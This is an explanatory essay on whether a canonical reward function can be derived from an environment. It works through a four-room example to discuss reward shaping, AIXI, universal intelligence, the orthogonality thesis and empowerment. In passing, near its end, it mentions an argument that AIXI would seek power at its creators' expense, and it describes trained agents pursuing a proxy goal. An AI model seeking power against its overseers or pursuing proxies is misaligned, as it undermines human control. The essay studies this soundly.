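# Can a Reward Function Be Derived from the Environment? Arbitrary and Canonical Rewards for General Agents

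## Reward, environment and the meanings of "canonical"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical score as it can. The system is called the agent, the score is the reward, and the rule that assigns the score is the reward function. For example, a program that learns backgammon might receive 1 for winning a game and 0 for everything else. A person usually writes the reward function or collects human judgements from which a program estimates one. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field, Murphy (2025) says this is the user's job.

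In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) judged that for most real-world tasks, people find it difficult or impossible to write the reward function down as a procedure. One of their examples is as simple as a robot fitting a peg into a hole using camera images. Writing a reward function for a general agent, meaning one able to pursue a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments, is harder still, because it has no single obvious task. This raises the question of whether the environment could supply the reward. Perhaps the layout of the agent's world, the conditions of survival in it, or the resources and people it contains already determine what the agent should pursue. Asking this precisely requires some vocabulary and some care with the word "canonical", which covers three different claims.

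### Four rooms and two goals

In the standard model, time runs in steps. At each step the agent observes the current state and picks an action, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the old state and the action. Together with a reward function, this model is called a Markov decision process, or MDP. The states, actions and transition probabilities without the reward function are called a controlled Markov process, which is what "environment" means below.

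An agent with three actions moves among four rooms: a Hub, a Dock, a Library and a Pit. This environment is small enough to work through by hand.

| Room | Action 1 leads to | Action 2 leads to | Action 3 leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | Dock | Library | Pit |
| Dock | Hub | Dock | Dock |
| Library | Hub | Library | Hub or Library, equal chance |
| Pit | Pit | Pit | Pit |

The agent can stay in the Dock or the Library for as long as it has steps left, and it can leave either one, but it can never leave the Pit. The names are only labels, and the table does not make the Dock pleasant or the Pit unpleasant.

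A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Three actions in four rooms allow 3⁴ = 81 policies without randomness. To rank them one needs rewards, and a way of adding rewards up over time. The usual way is the discounted return,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ for the second and so on, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. Murphy gives γ two jobs: it keeps the endless sum finite, provided the rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, and it puts more weight on rewards that come soon. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. The sums below use γ = 0.9 unless they say otherwise, which fits an agent with about ten steps to run.

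We can define two reward functions. The first gives a reward of 1 for every step that ends in the Dock and 0 for all others. The second does the same for the Pit. A reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and we can calculate the other returns by working backwards from this value.

| Starting room | Best move if the Dock pays | Return | Best move if the Pit pays | Return |
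|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | Go to the Dock | 10 | Go to the Pit | 10 |
| Dock | Stay | 10 | Return to the Hub | 9 |
| Library | Return to the Hub | 9 | Return to the Hub | 9 |
| Pit | All moves equal | 0 | All moves equal | 10 |

The two agents go in opposite directions from the Hub, although the doors are the same for both. The policy that earns 10 under one reward function earns 0 under the other. A third reward function, which gives a reward of 1 everywhere, makes all 81 policies optimal. The layout limits what an agent can do, but so far it gives no reason to choose one available action over another.

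The discount factor raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Suppose the Dock gives a reward of 1 per step and jumping from the Hub into the Pit gives a single reward of 4. At γ = 0.9, the Dock's rewards total 10 after discounting, so the agent goes there. At γ = 0.5, they total only 2, so the agent jumps. Gleave and colleagues include γ with the states and transitions when they define an MDP without its reward, but these don't determine its value. Anyone who hopes to derive a goal from the states and transitions therefore needs another source for γ.

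The practice of writing goals as sums of numbers rests on the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. It is the claim that any goal or purpose can be treated as maximizing the expected total of a single numerical signal, the reward. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count it among the field's dogmas. They admit that the word is harsh for what began as an open hypothesis, but observe that researchers often presuppose it. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, show that it holds exactly when the preferences behind a goal obey five axioms. Even if the hypothesis is entirely true, it implies only that some reward function encodes each goal. It gives no basis for choosing between Dock-seeking and Pit-seeking, since reward functions can encode both.

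### Inside the agent or outside it

The usual diagram of reinforcement learning shows an arrow marked "reward" running from a box for the environment to a box for the agent. This can misleadingly suggest that the environment already supplies the reward, leaving no question about where the reward comes from.

In *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, Barto (2012), Sutton's co-author on the field's best-known textbook, explains what is wrong with this reading. In his version of the diagram, the reward arrow starts from a "critic", a component in the environment box that turns states into numbers. But he points out that the agent box represents only the part of an animal or robot that learns from reward. Everything else belongs to the environment, including the rest of the animal's nervous system, so the critic can be in the agent's environment and still be inside the animal's head.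 Barto then redraws the diagram, dividing the environment into parts external and internal to the organism and putting the critic in the internal part. In this version, every reward signal arises within the organism, even when a pat on the head triggers it.

Other authors put the critic elsewhere. Murphy's book uses two arrangements. In its opening diagram, the agent computes its own rewards by comparing its internal state with an internal goal, but in its definition of an MDP, the environment sends them. Bowling and colleagues treat the two arrangements as separate cases. In the first, the agent can compute the reward from what it observes. In the second, a designer, who may observe more than the agent does, sends the reward as an extra signal. Their result extends from the first case to the second.

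None of this affects where the content of the reward comes from. A transmitter on the wall of the Dock could send a 1 whenever the agent arrives, or a circuit inside the agent could output a 1 whenever its camera recognises the Dock. Moving the critic changes the wiring but not the rule from states to numbers, so the returns and optimal policies stay the same. In both cases, somebody chose the Dock as the room to reward.

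Barto says explicitly that the conventional theory does not explain where rewards come from. Its users take a reward signal as given, and they need only a bounded function from states, or from states and actions, to numbers for the problem to be well posed. Barto considers this a strength, because mathematics that makes no assumption about how rewards arise applies to many problems in which they arise differently. That seems right, but it also means that the mathematics gives no reason to prefer one bounded function to another.

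Barto, Singh and Lewis argue in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that rewards cannot be divided into extrinsic ones, which come from outside the agent, and intrinsic ones, which come from within. The reward an animal gets from food depends on both the food and how hungry the animal is, and a reward for curiosity depends on both outside events and how well the agent can predict them. A more workable definition is that an intrinsic reward is one the agent computes from its own experience or its own model of the world, such as a reward for surprise or control, and not from a task. This definition leaves open whether such a reward can do without a designer.

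### A standard representative for equivalent rewards

The most technical use of "canonical" comes from mathematics, where it often means the standard member of a family of equivalent things. For example, 1/2 is the canonical form of 2/4 and 3/6. Reward functions also form such families, because very different reward values can produce the same behaviour.

Suppose a programmer wants the Dock-seeking agent to learn faster, and adds a bonus of 2 for every arrival in the Hub, on the theory that the Hub leads to the Dock. The bonus backfires. The agent now does best by shuttling between Hub and Dock, since each round trip pays 1 and then 2. The return is (1 + 0.9 × 2) / (1 − 0.81), or about 14.7, against 10 for staying put in the Dock. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known bugs in this practice, called reward shaping, to bonuses of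 the wrong form. In the right form, the programmer chooses a function Φ, the potential, that gives each state a number, and replaces the reward R with

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state the agent leaves and s′ the state it enters. Let Φ be 2 for the Hub and 0 for the other rooms. Entering the Hub now pays an extra 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Leaving costs 2, but one step later, so that discounting brings the cost down to 1.8 as well. The detour through the Hub gains nothing.

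This cancellation happens on every path. The discounted extras are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), then γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂), and so on, so the first term of each cancels the second term of the next. After T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left, and with a bounded potential and γ below 1, the first of these terms goes to zero as T grows. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state and not on what the agent does, so the ranking of policies stays the same. With the Hub potential above, the return from going to the Dock and staying there falls from 10 to 8, and every other plan that starts in the Hub also loses 2.

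Shaping can disguise a goal. If the Pit has a potential of 10 and the other rooms have 0, the step from the Hub into the Pit now gives a reward of 9, while the step into the Dock still gives 1. The optimal policy still goes to the Dock, because every further step in the Pit gives −1 and the discounted rewards for the whole stay sum to 0. Someone who looked only for the largest reward would wrongly conclude that the agent seeks the Pit.

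Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant also leaves the optimal policies unchanged, and adding a constant is a special case of shaping. Gleave and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when shaping and positive scaling together turn one into the other. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are. Ng and colleagues proved that shaping is the only way of adding to a reward that guarantees this.

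Reward functions that are not equivalent under this definition can still have the same optimal policies in a particular environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the full set of transformations that preserve optimal policies. For example, if the Dock-seeking agent gets an extra reward of 0.5 for each step that ends in the Library, its behaviour doesn't change, because starting from the Hub and visiting the Library on the way yields at most 8.6, while going straight to the Dock yields 10. But if the Dock is then bricked up, the agent with the extra reward goes to the Library and stays there. Without the extra reward, every remaining policy has a return of 0, so the agent might end up anywhere. Gleave and colleagues use a similar case to warn that a reward which looks right in one environment may produce bad behaviour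 in another. A general agent has to cope with many environments, so the stricter definition of equivalence is the right one for it.

Having sorted rewards into families, they pick a representative and call it the "canonically shaped reward". Their aim was practical: they wanted to measure how far apart two reward functions are without training an agent on each. The recipe adds three averages to the original reward:

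C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here E is the average, S and S′ are independent random draws from some distribution over states, and A is a random draw from some distribution over actions. The averages cancel any potential in R. If all four rooms are equally likely, the Dock reward becomes 0.75 for a step that ends in the Dock and −0.25 for any other step. The two shaped versions above, with the potential on the Hub or on the Pit, give the same values. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) describes the result as a canonical form free of the effect of shaping, and *STARC* (2023) describes it as a single representative of an equivalence class. Differences of scale remain, and Gleave and colleagues remove them afterwards by comparing rewards through their correlation.

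The recipe cannot supply a goal to an agent that lacks one, because it needs a reward function to start from. Applied to the Pit reward, it gives 0.75 for the Pit and −0.25 for everywhere else, which is as canonical as the result for the Dock. The choice of representative also depends on the distributions for S and A, which Gleave and colleagues call arbitrary. If the random draws land in the Dock half the time, the Dock reward becomes 0.5 for the Dock and −0.5 for everywhere else.

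Gleave and colleagues deliberately left the transition probabilities out of the calculation, so that a comparison would still hold if the environment changed. The averages therefore include moves that the rooms do not permit, such as one from the Pit to the Dock. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* criticises this because a learned reward function may be inaccurate for transitions unlike those in its training data. The omission also matters for whether a reward can be derived from the environment, because a calculation that ignores how the rooms connect can hardly reveal a goal implicit in those connections.

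### Uniqueness and authority

The other two meanings of "canonical" bear on whether an environment can supply its own reward function. A reward function is canonical in one sense if the environment determines it uniquely, and in the other if it has authority, so that agents ought to pursue what it rewards.

A reward is derived if a fixed rule computes it from the environment, or from the agent's relation to the environment, but a derived reward need not be unique. Such rules are easy to write. "Give 1 for each step that ends in the room that is hardest to leave" yields a reward for the Pit, while "Give 1 for each step that ends in the room with the most exits" yields a reward for the Hub. Each rule gives a definite answer for the four rooms without anyone inspecting them and choosing one. But the answers conflict, and nothing in the table of doors determines which rule to apply. A derived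 reward is canonical in the sense of uniqueness only if the environment determines it with no further choice by a designer, and choosing the rule counts as such a choice.

Shaping and positive scaling don't change which behaviour is optimal, so uniqueness should require only a single family of equivalent rewards, not one exact table of numbers. Even that is a demanding requirement, as the two rules for the Pit and the Hub suggest.

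To say that a reward has authority is a different kind of claim, about what is worth pursuing. Deciding what is worth pursuing is a normative choice, which facts about the environment do not settle alone. Even if a proof showed that every reasonable rule, applied to the four rooms, gives the reward for the Pit, that would establish only that the reward is unique. It would still be an open question whether an agent ought to jump into the Pit, or whether anyone ought to build an agent that does. Conversely, the owner of the building may have the right to decide that the agent should look after the Library. A reward for staying in the Library would then have some authority over that agent, but the authority would come from the owner, not from the arrangement of the doors.

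## The argument that reward is arbitrary for a general agent

Theories of general agents usually treat the reward function as an arbitrary primitive, meaning an input that the theory needs but neither derives nor constrains. The argument is that a general agent can do well at many different goals, so a definition of its competence has to cover many reward functions and cannot single one out. The environment, such as a building's layout of rooms and doors, doesn't single one out either, because every policy in a fixed environment is optimal under some reward function. Knowing both the agent's competence and the full layout of the building is therefore not enough to determine what the agent should maximise.

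### A score that ranges over rewards

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions of intelligence, mostly from psychologists, and distilled them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then had to decide how an agent would learn its goal. Building the goal in would limit each agent to a single goal, and explaining it in words would require more language than dogs and cats have. They chose instead to give the agent a separate signal, a number that indicates how good its current situation is. The agent always tries to maximize the total it receives, and the theory doesn't specify what makes the number high or low. Legg and Hutter concede that an agent might be intelligent without having any goal, but argue that nobody could observe such intelligence and that it would have no practical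 consequence.

Their formula for the universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ whose probabilities a computer program can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. This weighting is a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses.

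An "environment" in this formula includes its reward. The four rooms with a reward for the Dock and the four rooms with a reward for the Pit are therefore two separate terms in the sum, and their weights should be close, because the two programs need differ only in which room they name. There is no discount factor. Legg and Hutter considered one and dropped it, since they wanted a single definition and not a family of definitions with a free parameter. The cap on total reward means that each environment has its own preference for early or late rewards built in. To respect the cap, let the paying room give 0.1 on the first step, 0.09 on the second and so on, which is a tenth of the discounted values at γ = 0.9. Three agents that start in the Hub then get these totals:

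| Agent | Dock pays | Pit pays | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the Dock and stays | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Goes to the Pit and stays | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tries the Dock, and if it doesn't pay, goes to the Pit | 1 | 0.81 | 0.905 |

The last agent does best because it uses the reward to find out which goal it has. The layout also matters, because an agent that tried the Pit first could never return to try the Dock. General competence therefore favours leaving the Pit until last, but only because this helps the agent find out its goal, which it still learns through the reward channel.

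The weights could conceivably favour particular goals indirectly, because simple rewards count for more than complicated ones. *Universal Intelligence* defends the weights by appealing to Occam's razor as the generally accepted standard of rational thinking. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that appeal, though it endorses judging intelligence by decisions across many environments. The weights also depend on which universal machine runs the programs.

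The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical ideal that no computer can run exactly. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its choice of action at step k in a single line:

a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] Σ_{q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The equation is easiest to read from the right. The last sum covers every program q that outputs a given sequence of observations o and rewards r when the universal computer U runs it on the agent's actions a. Each program has a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length, and the sum excludes programs that contradict what the agent has already seen. The square bracket adds up the rewards from now until the final step m. In the alternating sums and maxima, each sum averages over what the environment might send at that step, and each maximum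 picks the best action.

Hutter calls the model complete. Once someone has fixed the possible actions and percepts, the universal computer and the lifetime m, the equation determines everything AIXI does. But the reward r comes from outside, as one half of each percept. When Hutter imagines AIXI as the brain of a humanoid robot, he has to specify the reward himself. He proposes that it "should" combine the robot's well-being, such as its battery level and the condition of its body, with rewards and punishments from teachers. This is sensible, but it does not follow from the equation. Another engineer could connect r to something else, and the robot would maximise that equally well.

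### Reversing the sign

Legg and Hutter allowed only rewards between 0 and 1. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, add negative rewards, or punishments, and ask what happens to an agent that confuses the two. They call this agent π̄ the dual of the original agent π: it acts exactly as π would if every reward were a punishment and every punishment a reward. Each environment μ also has a dual, μ̄, which pays the same amounts with the opposite sign. When the dual agent meets the dual environment, the same events unfold with the same probabilities, and only the signs differ. So

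V(π̄, μ̄) = −V(π, μ)

If each environment also has the same complexity as its dual, the two carry equal weights and the sum changes sign, giving Υ(π̄) = −Υ(π). Equal complexity depends on the choice of universal machine. Alexander and Hutter build one that guarantees it by making every program begin with one of two keywords, which indicate whether positive numbers count as rewards or as punishments. They note that with a different machine, every agent could have a positive score. They defend the symmetric design by arguing that the sign of a reward is a convention, and that researchers in a parallel universe could use the opposite convention and have an equally valid theory.

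An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so its score equals its own negative and must be 0. For example, an agent that always goes to the Dock and stays there gets 1 if the Dock rewards it and −1 if the Dock punishes it, which sum to 0. An agent that leaves for good after the first punishment gets 1 and −0.1, which sum to more than 0.

If there were a canonical goal for the four rooms, an agent could work it out from the doors and pursue it without consulting the reward channel. With a symmetric machine, this agent would have a universal intelligence of exactly 0, however well it planned. That score is hardly evidence against canonical goals, because the measure counts only success at goals that come from outside and so assumes that goals come from there.

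A definition of intelligence that leaves out reward can still need a standard of what is good for the agent. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six definitions and considers the ability to predict the most promising. But he finds that prediction alone does not explain how predictions relate to behaviour and benefits, so he adds the ability to benefit from predictions, which requires such a standard.

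### Utilities in place of rewards

The reward channel is optional. A utility function assigns a number to a whole history of interaction, and a sum of rewards is one example. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) presents AIXI as the special case in which the utility of a history is the reward that the environment sends at its latest step. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) define a version of AIXI for any continuous utility function, so the percepts need not contain rewards. The agent keeps AIXI's weighted mixture of hypotheses about its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected utility.

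Continuity means, roughly, that events far enough in the future can change the utility only slightly. Wyeth and Hutter show that without it, an agent may have no best policy. Suppose a button gives a reward only once, equal to 1 − 1/t if the agent first presses it at step t. Waiting one more step before pressing always increases the reward, but never pressing gives no reward.

Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions after a finite time, so the designer must also choose whether to treat that as the agent's death or as ignorance about what comes next. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action pays 1 per step. A risky action pays 2, but each time there is an even chance that the interaction ends before the payment. The weights on successive steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1. If the end means death and the agent keeps only what it has collected,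 always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If the end means ignorance, a cautious agent assumes the lower payment, 1 per step, for the part it cannot predict. Always taking the risk is then worth 4/3, so the agent should take it. The best action therefore depends on how the designer interprets an unfinished history, even though the environment is the same in both calculations.

Alexander and Hutter similarly observe that subtracting 1 from every reward changes nothing for a fully informed agent whose interaction goes on forever. But if the agent can end the interaction, the zero point of the reward scale becomes part of the goal. For example, it makes no sense to quit a slot machine that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars, but one should quit immediately if every payout is reduced by 1 dollar.

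Wyeth and Hutter want users to be able to specify the agent's goals, partly because of an argument that AIXI would seek power at its creators' expense no matter what rewards they gave it. In their version, the theory describes how the agent predicts and plans, and the user provides the utility function. With discounting, Dock-seeking and Pit-seeking both satisfy the continuity condition.

### Every policy is optimal for something

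The claim about fixed environments has a two-line proof:

Take any policy π that assigns one action to each state, and let R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

Following π earns 1 at every step, which is the most that any policy can earn, so π is optimal.

This covers all 81 policies in the four rooms. For example, a reward of 1 for action 2 in the Hub and for action 1 in the Library makes it optimal to shuttle between the two rooms forever, with a return of 10, the highest possible. The proof doesn't depend on where the doors lead, so it would hold for any layout of the rooms.

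It does not make π the only optimal policy. An agent that goes from the Hub to the Dock and stays there never reaches the Library, so what it would do in the Library cannot affect its total reward under any reward function. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. This is a small qualification, since the two policies produce the same behaviour.

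A more natural complaint is that the reward in the proof is a cheat because it just copies the policy. In the same way, a falling stone maximises a reward for falling. Bowling and colleagues raise a related objection to defining goals by behaviour, which is that it would leave intelligence little to compute beyond carrying out the policy that defines the goal. That seems fair, but the argument doesn't need a reward that copies the policy. Seeking the Dock and seeking the Pit are both ordinary goals, and they require different moves from the Hub.

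A larger gap in the argument is the step from "every policy is optimal under some reward" to "the choice of reward is arbitrary". Legg and Hutter illustrate Occam's razor with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. It fits the rule 2k, which gives 10 as the next number, but it also fits 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, which gives 58. Few people would conclude that the next number is arbitrary. Similarly, some principle might favour one reward function over the others even though all of them are consistent with the doors. The proof cannot rule this out, but it does show that the principle would have to use something beyond the agent's competence and the transition probabilities.

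The comparison with number sequences also has a weakness. Someone who bets on 58 will learn whether they were right when the next number appears, but no further observation of the doors could show that the Pit was the wrong room to reward.

### Attempts to narrow the choice

In their 2021 paper *Reward Is Enough*, David Silver and colleagues proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can "be understood as subserving the maximization of reward" (quoted by Bowling and colleagues). This hypothesis supports the arbitrariness argument more than it undermines it, because it is about reward maximisation in general and suggests that a great many rewards would produce intelligence. One of the paper's examples is a reward of 1 for each round pebble the agent collects. In a rich enough world, an agent might need tools, vehicles and the cooperation of other people to collect pebbles really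 well. If this reward is enough to produce intelligence, so are countless others, and an observer who knew only that an agent was intelligent would know very little about what it was maximising.

Abel and colleagues instead ask which tasks rewards can express. In their thought experiment, a designer called Alice has to convey a task to a learning agent called Bob using only a Markov reward function, which depends on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on the earlier history. Suppose Bob passes through two states and has two actions in each. Alice accepts action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, or the reverse, but not the same action in both. Any Markov reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal makes both actions optimal in each state, so it also makes repeating an action optimal.

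Such cases are common. Abel and colleagues ran experiments on small environments, most of which had four states and three actions, like the four rooms. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and checked whether some reward could make exactly those policies optimal. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no such reward. The share of sets with such a reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

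These findings don't contradict the two-line proof, which makes a given policy optimal without having to exclude all others. They don't narrow the choice of goal either, since they show that there are goals Markov rewards can't express in addition to those they can. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that takes an environment and a task, and either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It needs the task as an input, so it can't derive a reward from the environment alone. One of their theorems, which bears directly on general agents, shows that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward working in all of them. Alice may therefore need to know which environment Bob will be in before she can choose a reward for him, even if she knows exactly what she wants him to do.

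The axioms of Bowling and colleagues come closest to deriving a reward. They start with preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories. The first four axioms are the standard ones for rational choice under risk, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- The preferences rank any two gambles, possibly as equally good.
- They contain no cycles.
- Mixing the same third outcome into two gambles, with the same probability, does not change which is better.
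- For any outcome between a better and a worse one, some gamble on those two is exactly as good.

The fifth axiom concerns delay. Putting a step t in front of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that doesn't depend on the histories. Preferences that satisfy all five axioms correspond to a utility function u with

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

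where t·h is the history that starts with t and continues with h. The reward r is unique apart from a positive scale factor, and the preferences determine the discount factor as well.

This is the sort of uniqueness theorem that a canonical reward would need. It even determines γ, which the states and transitions could not. But it derives the reward from preferences, and the axioms don't settle where the preferences come from. If preferences that favour the Dock over the Pit satisfy the axioms, then swapping the two rooms throughout gives preferences that favour the Pit and satisfy the axioms just as well. Bowling and colleagues also assume at the outset that goals make no reference to the environment, and that the environment only limits the histories an agent can bring about. Their framework therefore excludes preferences that come from the environment by assumption rather than by proof.

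### The orthogonality thesis

In philosophy, the closest counterpart to the arbitrariness argument is the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom put forward in his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that an agent's intelligence, whether low or high, puts almost no limit in principle on what its final goal can be, meaning the goal that it pursues for its own sake. Stuart Armstrong defended a slightly narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). He claims that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal, as long as the goal isn't too complex for them and doesn't refer to their own intelligence. The second condition excludes cases such as an agent whose goal is to be stupid.

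AIXI with a general utility function comes close to proving the thesis for idealised agents, because one can change its goal without changing the rest of the agent. Extending the thesis to agents that someone could actually build takes more argument. Armstrong argues that if the thesis were false, there would have to be some goal that no efficient machine could pursue, even if a society with a million years and enormous resources did its best to build one. That is hard to believe of a goal like collecting pebbles, though this argument relies on plausibility and doesn't prove the thesis.

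Alexander and Hutter face the same issue when they interpret negative scores. In their measure, an agent that reliably collects punishments has negative intelligence. But getting every answer wrong on a true-false test is as hard as getting every answer right, so one might suppose that the agent meant to collect punishments and use the absolute value of its score. They remark that this would fit Bostrom's thesis better. They accept both versions, with the signed score measuring performance and the absolute score measuring how consistently the agent can push rewards in either direction.

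The orthogonality thesis is distinct from the arbitrariness argument because it concerns which agents are possible. Even if the four rooms did single out a goal, the thesis would still hold as long as an intelligent agent could fail to adopt that goal. The thesis also does not establish which goals are likely, and some moral realists, who believe that there are objective moral truths, doubt that a sufficiently intelligent agent would ignore those truths.

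### What a canonical reward would be good for

The designer of a narrow system can mostly ignore this because the task supplies the reward. The rules of chess define a win, so the engineers who built IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did not have to justify checkmate as a goal. Legg and Hutter use Deep Blue as their example of a system with a very high value in one complex environment and very low universal intelligence. An agent with high universal intelligence has no single game whose rules could supply its reward. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) describes Universal AI, the theory to which AIXI belongs, as the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence. If that is right, progress along the continuum will not by itself supply a goal.

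Designers find reward functions hard to write, and with a canonical reward they could instead compute the right one from a description of the environment. A canonical reward could also be dangerous, if capable agents would pursue it whatever their designers want. The argument that AIXI would seek power under any scheme of rewards describes a danger of this kind. Evidence that agents would pursue a particular reward whatever their designers want would not show that it is the right one to give them.

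### Reward and the goals of trained agents

One objection applies to the whole discussion. In his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that reward shapes an agent during training, but that this does not make it the agent's goal.

A small calculation illustrates his point. In a simple training method called policy gradient, a program keeps a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the three actions in the Hub start with equal scores, so the agent takes each with probability 1/3. It goes to the Dock and gets a return of 10. With a step size of 0.1, the update raises the score for the Dock door by 0.1 × 10 × 2/3, or about 0.67, and lowers the other two scores by about 0.33 each. The probability of going to the Dock rises to roughly 0.58. The return affects only the size of the change. The agent is now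 more likely to use that door, but it need not represent reward at all, let alone desire it.

In a large neural network, training strengthens whatever internal processes led to the rewarded action. If a lamp always hung in the Dock during training, the agent may have learned to head for the lamp. An agent that learned this would go to the Pit if the lamp were moved there, even though the reward function never favoured the Pit.

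Turner's point is a good one about trained systems, though it does not apply to AIXI, whose equation explicitly maximises future reward. A designer could find a canonical reward, train an agent on it, and still get an agent that pursues something else. But the agent's goal would be just as arbitrary. An agent that seeks the lamp and one that seeks the Dock can be equally competent, and nothing about the doors makes either goal preferable. Which agent a designer gets depends on who hung the lamp, and the details of training may well determine it, but that is a question for experiments.

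## Rewards derived from control and open options

From the Hub, an agent can choose among three rooms for its next step, while in the Pit its choices make no difference. This contrast follows from the table of doors, whatever the agent's goal. Several researchers have therefore proposed rewarding an agent for its control over the future, or for the variety of futures open to it. The best-known proposals are empowerment, causal entropic forces and the maximum occupancy principle. None of them needs a task, but they differ on which of the four rooms is best.

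### Empowerment as channel capacity

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. The idea comes from information theory, where a channel is anything that carries a message from a sender to a receiver, and its capacity is the most information it can carry per use, in bits. Here the message is the agent's action, and the receiver has to work it out from the state that follows. The empowerment of a state s is

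E(s) = max over p(a|s) of I(A; S′ | s)

where A is the action, S′ is the next state and p(a|s) gives a probability to each action. The mutual information I is a difference between two entropies:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

Entropy, H, measures uncertainty, and N equally likely outcomes have an entropy of log₂ N bits. The first term is large when the agent could end up in many states. The second term subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the action is known.

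In the Hub, each action leads to a different room, so the second term is 0. The first is largest when all three actions are equally likely, which gives log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. The Dock has only two possible next rooms and gets 1 bit. In the Library, the third action is a coin toss. An agent that chose all three actions equally often would end up in the Hub half the time, so the first term would be 1 bit. But the coin toss would leave 1 bit of uncertainty in a third of cases, so the second term would be 0.333 and the difference only 0.667. Leaving out the third action raises the difference to its maximum of 1 bit. The Pit gets 0.

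If the reward at each step is the empowerment of the room the agent enters, the best policy is to alternate between the Hub and either side room, for an average of (1.585 + 1)/2, or 1.29 bits a step. Starting from the Hub at γ = 0.9, the return is about 12.8, against 10 for going to the Dock and staying there. The same policy is optimal for every discount factor, so the missing value of γ doesn't matter here. However, the reward doesn't distinguish between the Dock and the Library.

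The Hub has the highest empowerment only because action 3 leads to the Pit, although this agent never takes that action there. If action 3 led to the Dock instead, the Hub would also have an empowerment of 1 bit, and the agent would have no reason to return to it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain that the action probabilities that achieve the capacity are not the ones the agent follows, because empowerment measures what the agent could do. An option to do something irreversible therefore counts as much as any other. Empowerment also does not account for what the options might be worth, whereas POWER, a measure from Alex Turner and co-authors, does so by averaging over many possible reward functions.

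### Horizons and sensors

One step is often too short. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an environment that shows 0 after the agent's first action, and after the second shows 1 if the two actions differed and 0 if they matched. Neither action alone carries any information about the next observation, so one-step empowerment is 0. Together they determine the final observation, which is worth 1 bit. The many-step form handles such cases by treating a whole sequence of n actions as the message:

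Eₙ(s) = max over p(a₁…aₙ|s) of I(A₁…Aₙ; Sₙ | s)

where Sₙ is the state after the last action. In the four rooms, this changes the answer:

| Room | One-step empowerment | Two-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | 1.585 | 2 |
| Dock | 1 | 2 |
| Library | 1 | 2 |
| Pit | 0 | 0 |

With a two-step horizon, an agent in any room but the Pit can end in any of the four rooms. Four distinguishable outcomes give log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and longer horizons do not increase this value. The Hub therefore loses the advantage it had with a one-step horizon, and every policy that stays out of the Pit is optimal.

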